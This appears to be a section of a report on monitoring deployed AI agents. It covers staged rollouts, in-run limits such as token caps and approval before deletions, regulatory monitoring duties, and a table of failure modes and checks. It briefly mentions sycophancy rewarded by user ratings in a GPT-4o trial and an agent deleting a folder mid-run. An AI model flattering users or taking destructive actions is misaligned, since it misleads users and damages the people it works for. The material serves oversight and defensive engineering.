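Even a good test set lacks some conditions of real use. An operator can limit the damage from problems the tests miss by first giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing their results with everyone else's over the same hours. Overloaded servers, holidays and runs of unusually hard requests affect both groups, so they largely cancel out, which they would not do in a comparison of this week with last week.

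Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and completes 58 percent of them, and a new version lowers that rate by 3 percentage points. If 5 percent of tasks go to the new version, the operator collects the roughly 2,200 results needed to detect the drop with 80 percent power in about 11 hours. Only one user in twenty gets the worse service during that time. An agent with 100 tasks a day would need well over a year at the same split, so a small operator can hope to catch only large drops this way.

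When comparing versions, the operator should assign each user, rather than each request, to one version, because an agent's memory and earlier messages affect what it does next. One user's tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so assigning by user means the comparison needs more tasks. It also needs a measure of success that doesn't favor the fault. Users' ratings favored sycophancy in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

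A short trial will miss faults that take time to develop, such as a memory that fills up after 100 days. It can also miss faults that depend on load, because the servers may handle 5 percent of the traffic but collapse under all of it. Increasing the new version's share of traffic in stages, with a pause at each, reduces that risk.

### Limits inside a run

An agent that goes wrong at step 200 can delete a folder at step 202, long before the next test round or rollout report. Because the harness handles every step, it can intervene during the run. It can cap the number of tokens, steps or minutes, stop the run after several identical tool calls, and require human approval before the agent deletes anything.

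Past runs show where to set a token budget. If the median healthy run uses 40,000 tokens and 99 percent use fewer than 200,000, a limit of 200,000 will cut off one healthy run in a hundred and hold a runaway agent to five times the median. Counting the runs that hit the limit also helps detect changes without extra testing. If 40 out of 1,000 runs hit it today instead of the usual ten, something has almost certainly changed. The harness must report that a run was cut off rather than return the partial text as a finished answer.

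Checks on intermediate results can raise an agent's success rate on long tasks as well as contain the damage from errors. With a success rate of 99 percent per step, an agent completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks. If the harness verifies the result after every ten steps and lets the agent redo a failed block once, each block succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.99¹⁰)² = 0.991, and the whole task with probability 0.991¹⁰, or about 91 percent. The retries add only about 10 percent more steps. This assumes that the check catches every error and that a second attempt is independent of the first, so the gain will be smaller if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

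Limits on retries prevent the overload loops that can stop a service within minutes. A service with capacity for 300 requests a second is safe only below 150 if clients may retry each request once. If the clients together may retry at most 5 percent of requests, it is safe up to about 286, which is enough for a normal load of 280.

These limits won't catch a run of ordinary length that ends in a plausible wrong answer. Probes of a model's activations can detect some failures as they develop, but most of their alarms are false, and the operator needs access to the model.

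### What official guidance asks

Regulators mostly ask for a monitoring plan and leave the frequency to the company. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, but the article sets no interval.

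The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone those requirements, partly because technical standards were late. The main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in some regulated products. Providers of that AI may therefore have to monitor their systems two years before the systems have to meet the main requirements.

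In the United States, the report by Rao and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets no frequency either. Its definition of monitoring covers both continuous measurement and occasional studies, and it divides monitoring into six categories, from whether the system works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. One interval could hardly suit all six, because software can check every second whether a service is responding, while effects on society may take years to measure.

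The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise set no common testing interval in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software, which encourages makers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure how well such devices perform in real use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation. Under its rules on planned updates, a maker can get advance approval for specified changes if it also specifies how it will test each one.

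### Matching the check to the failure

The table pairs each mechanism with the check likely to detect it soonest. The pairings are based on how the mechanisms and checks work, because nobody has compared all these checks on the same deployed service.

| What fails | Check likely to see it soonest | When the alarm can come | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors compound over a long task | Verified intermediate results in every run | During the run, before the task fails | Steps that software can't verify |
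| A resource fills up | Counter of capacity in use, with its daily growth | Days or weeks before the limit | Limits that nobody has identified |
| Errors cause more errors, with feedback growing slowly | Further errors or retries per error; recovery time | Before the collapse, if the approach is slow enough | Feedback through a path nobody measures |
| A large shock starts a feedback loop | Queue length and a cap on retries | Within seconds or minutes; the cap may prevent the loop | Loops that don't involve retries |
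| Inputs move beyond the training data | Range checks or disagreement between models | As soon as a large enough batch has arrived | Changed answers to familiar inputs |
| The operator's own update is faulty | Tests before release, then gradual rollout | Before release, or while few users have it | Conditions absent from the tests; faults that develop slowly |
| A provider changes the model without notice | Hourly change detection, followed by a quality test | Within about a day | Harness faults; faults in a small share of requests |
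| A data feed changes its format | Format check on every record | With the first impossible value | Values that are valid but wrong |
| An agent takes one destructive action | Restricted access and approval before the command | Before the damage | Harmful actions that look routine |
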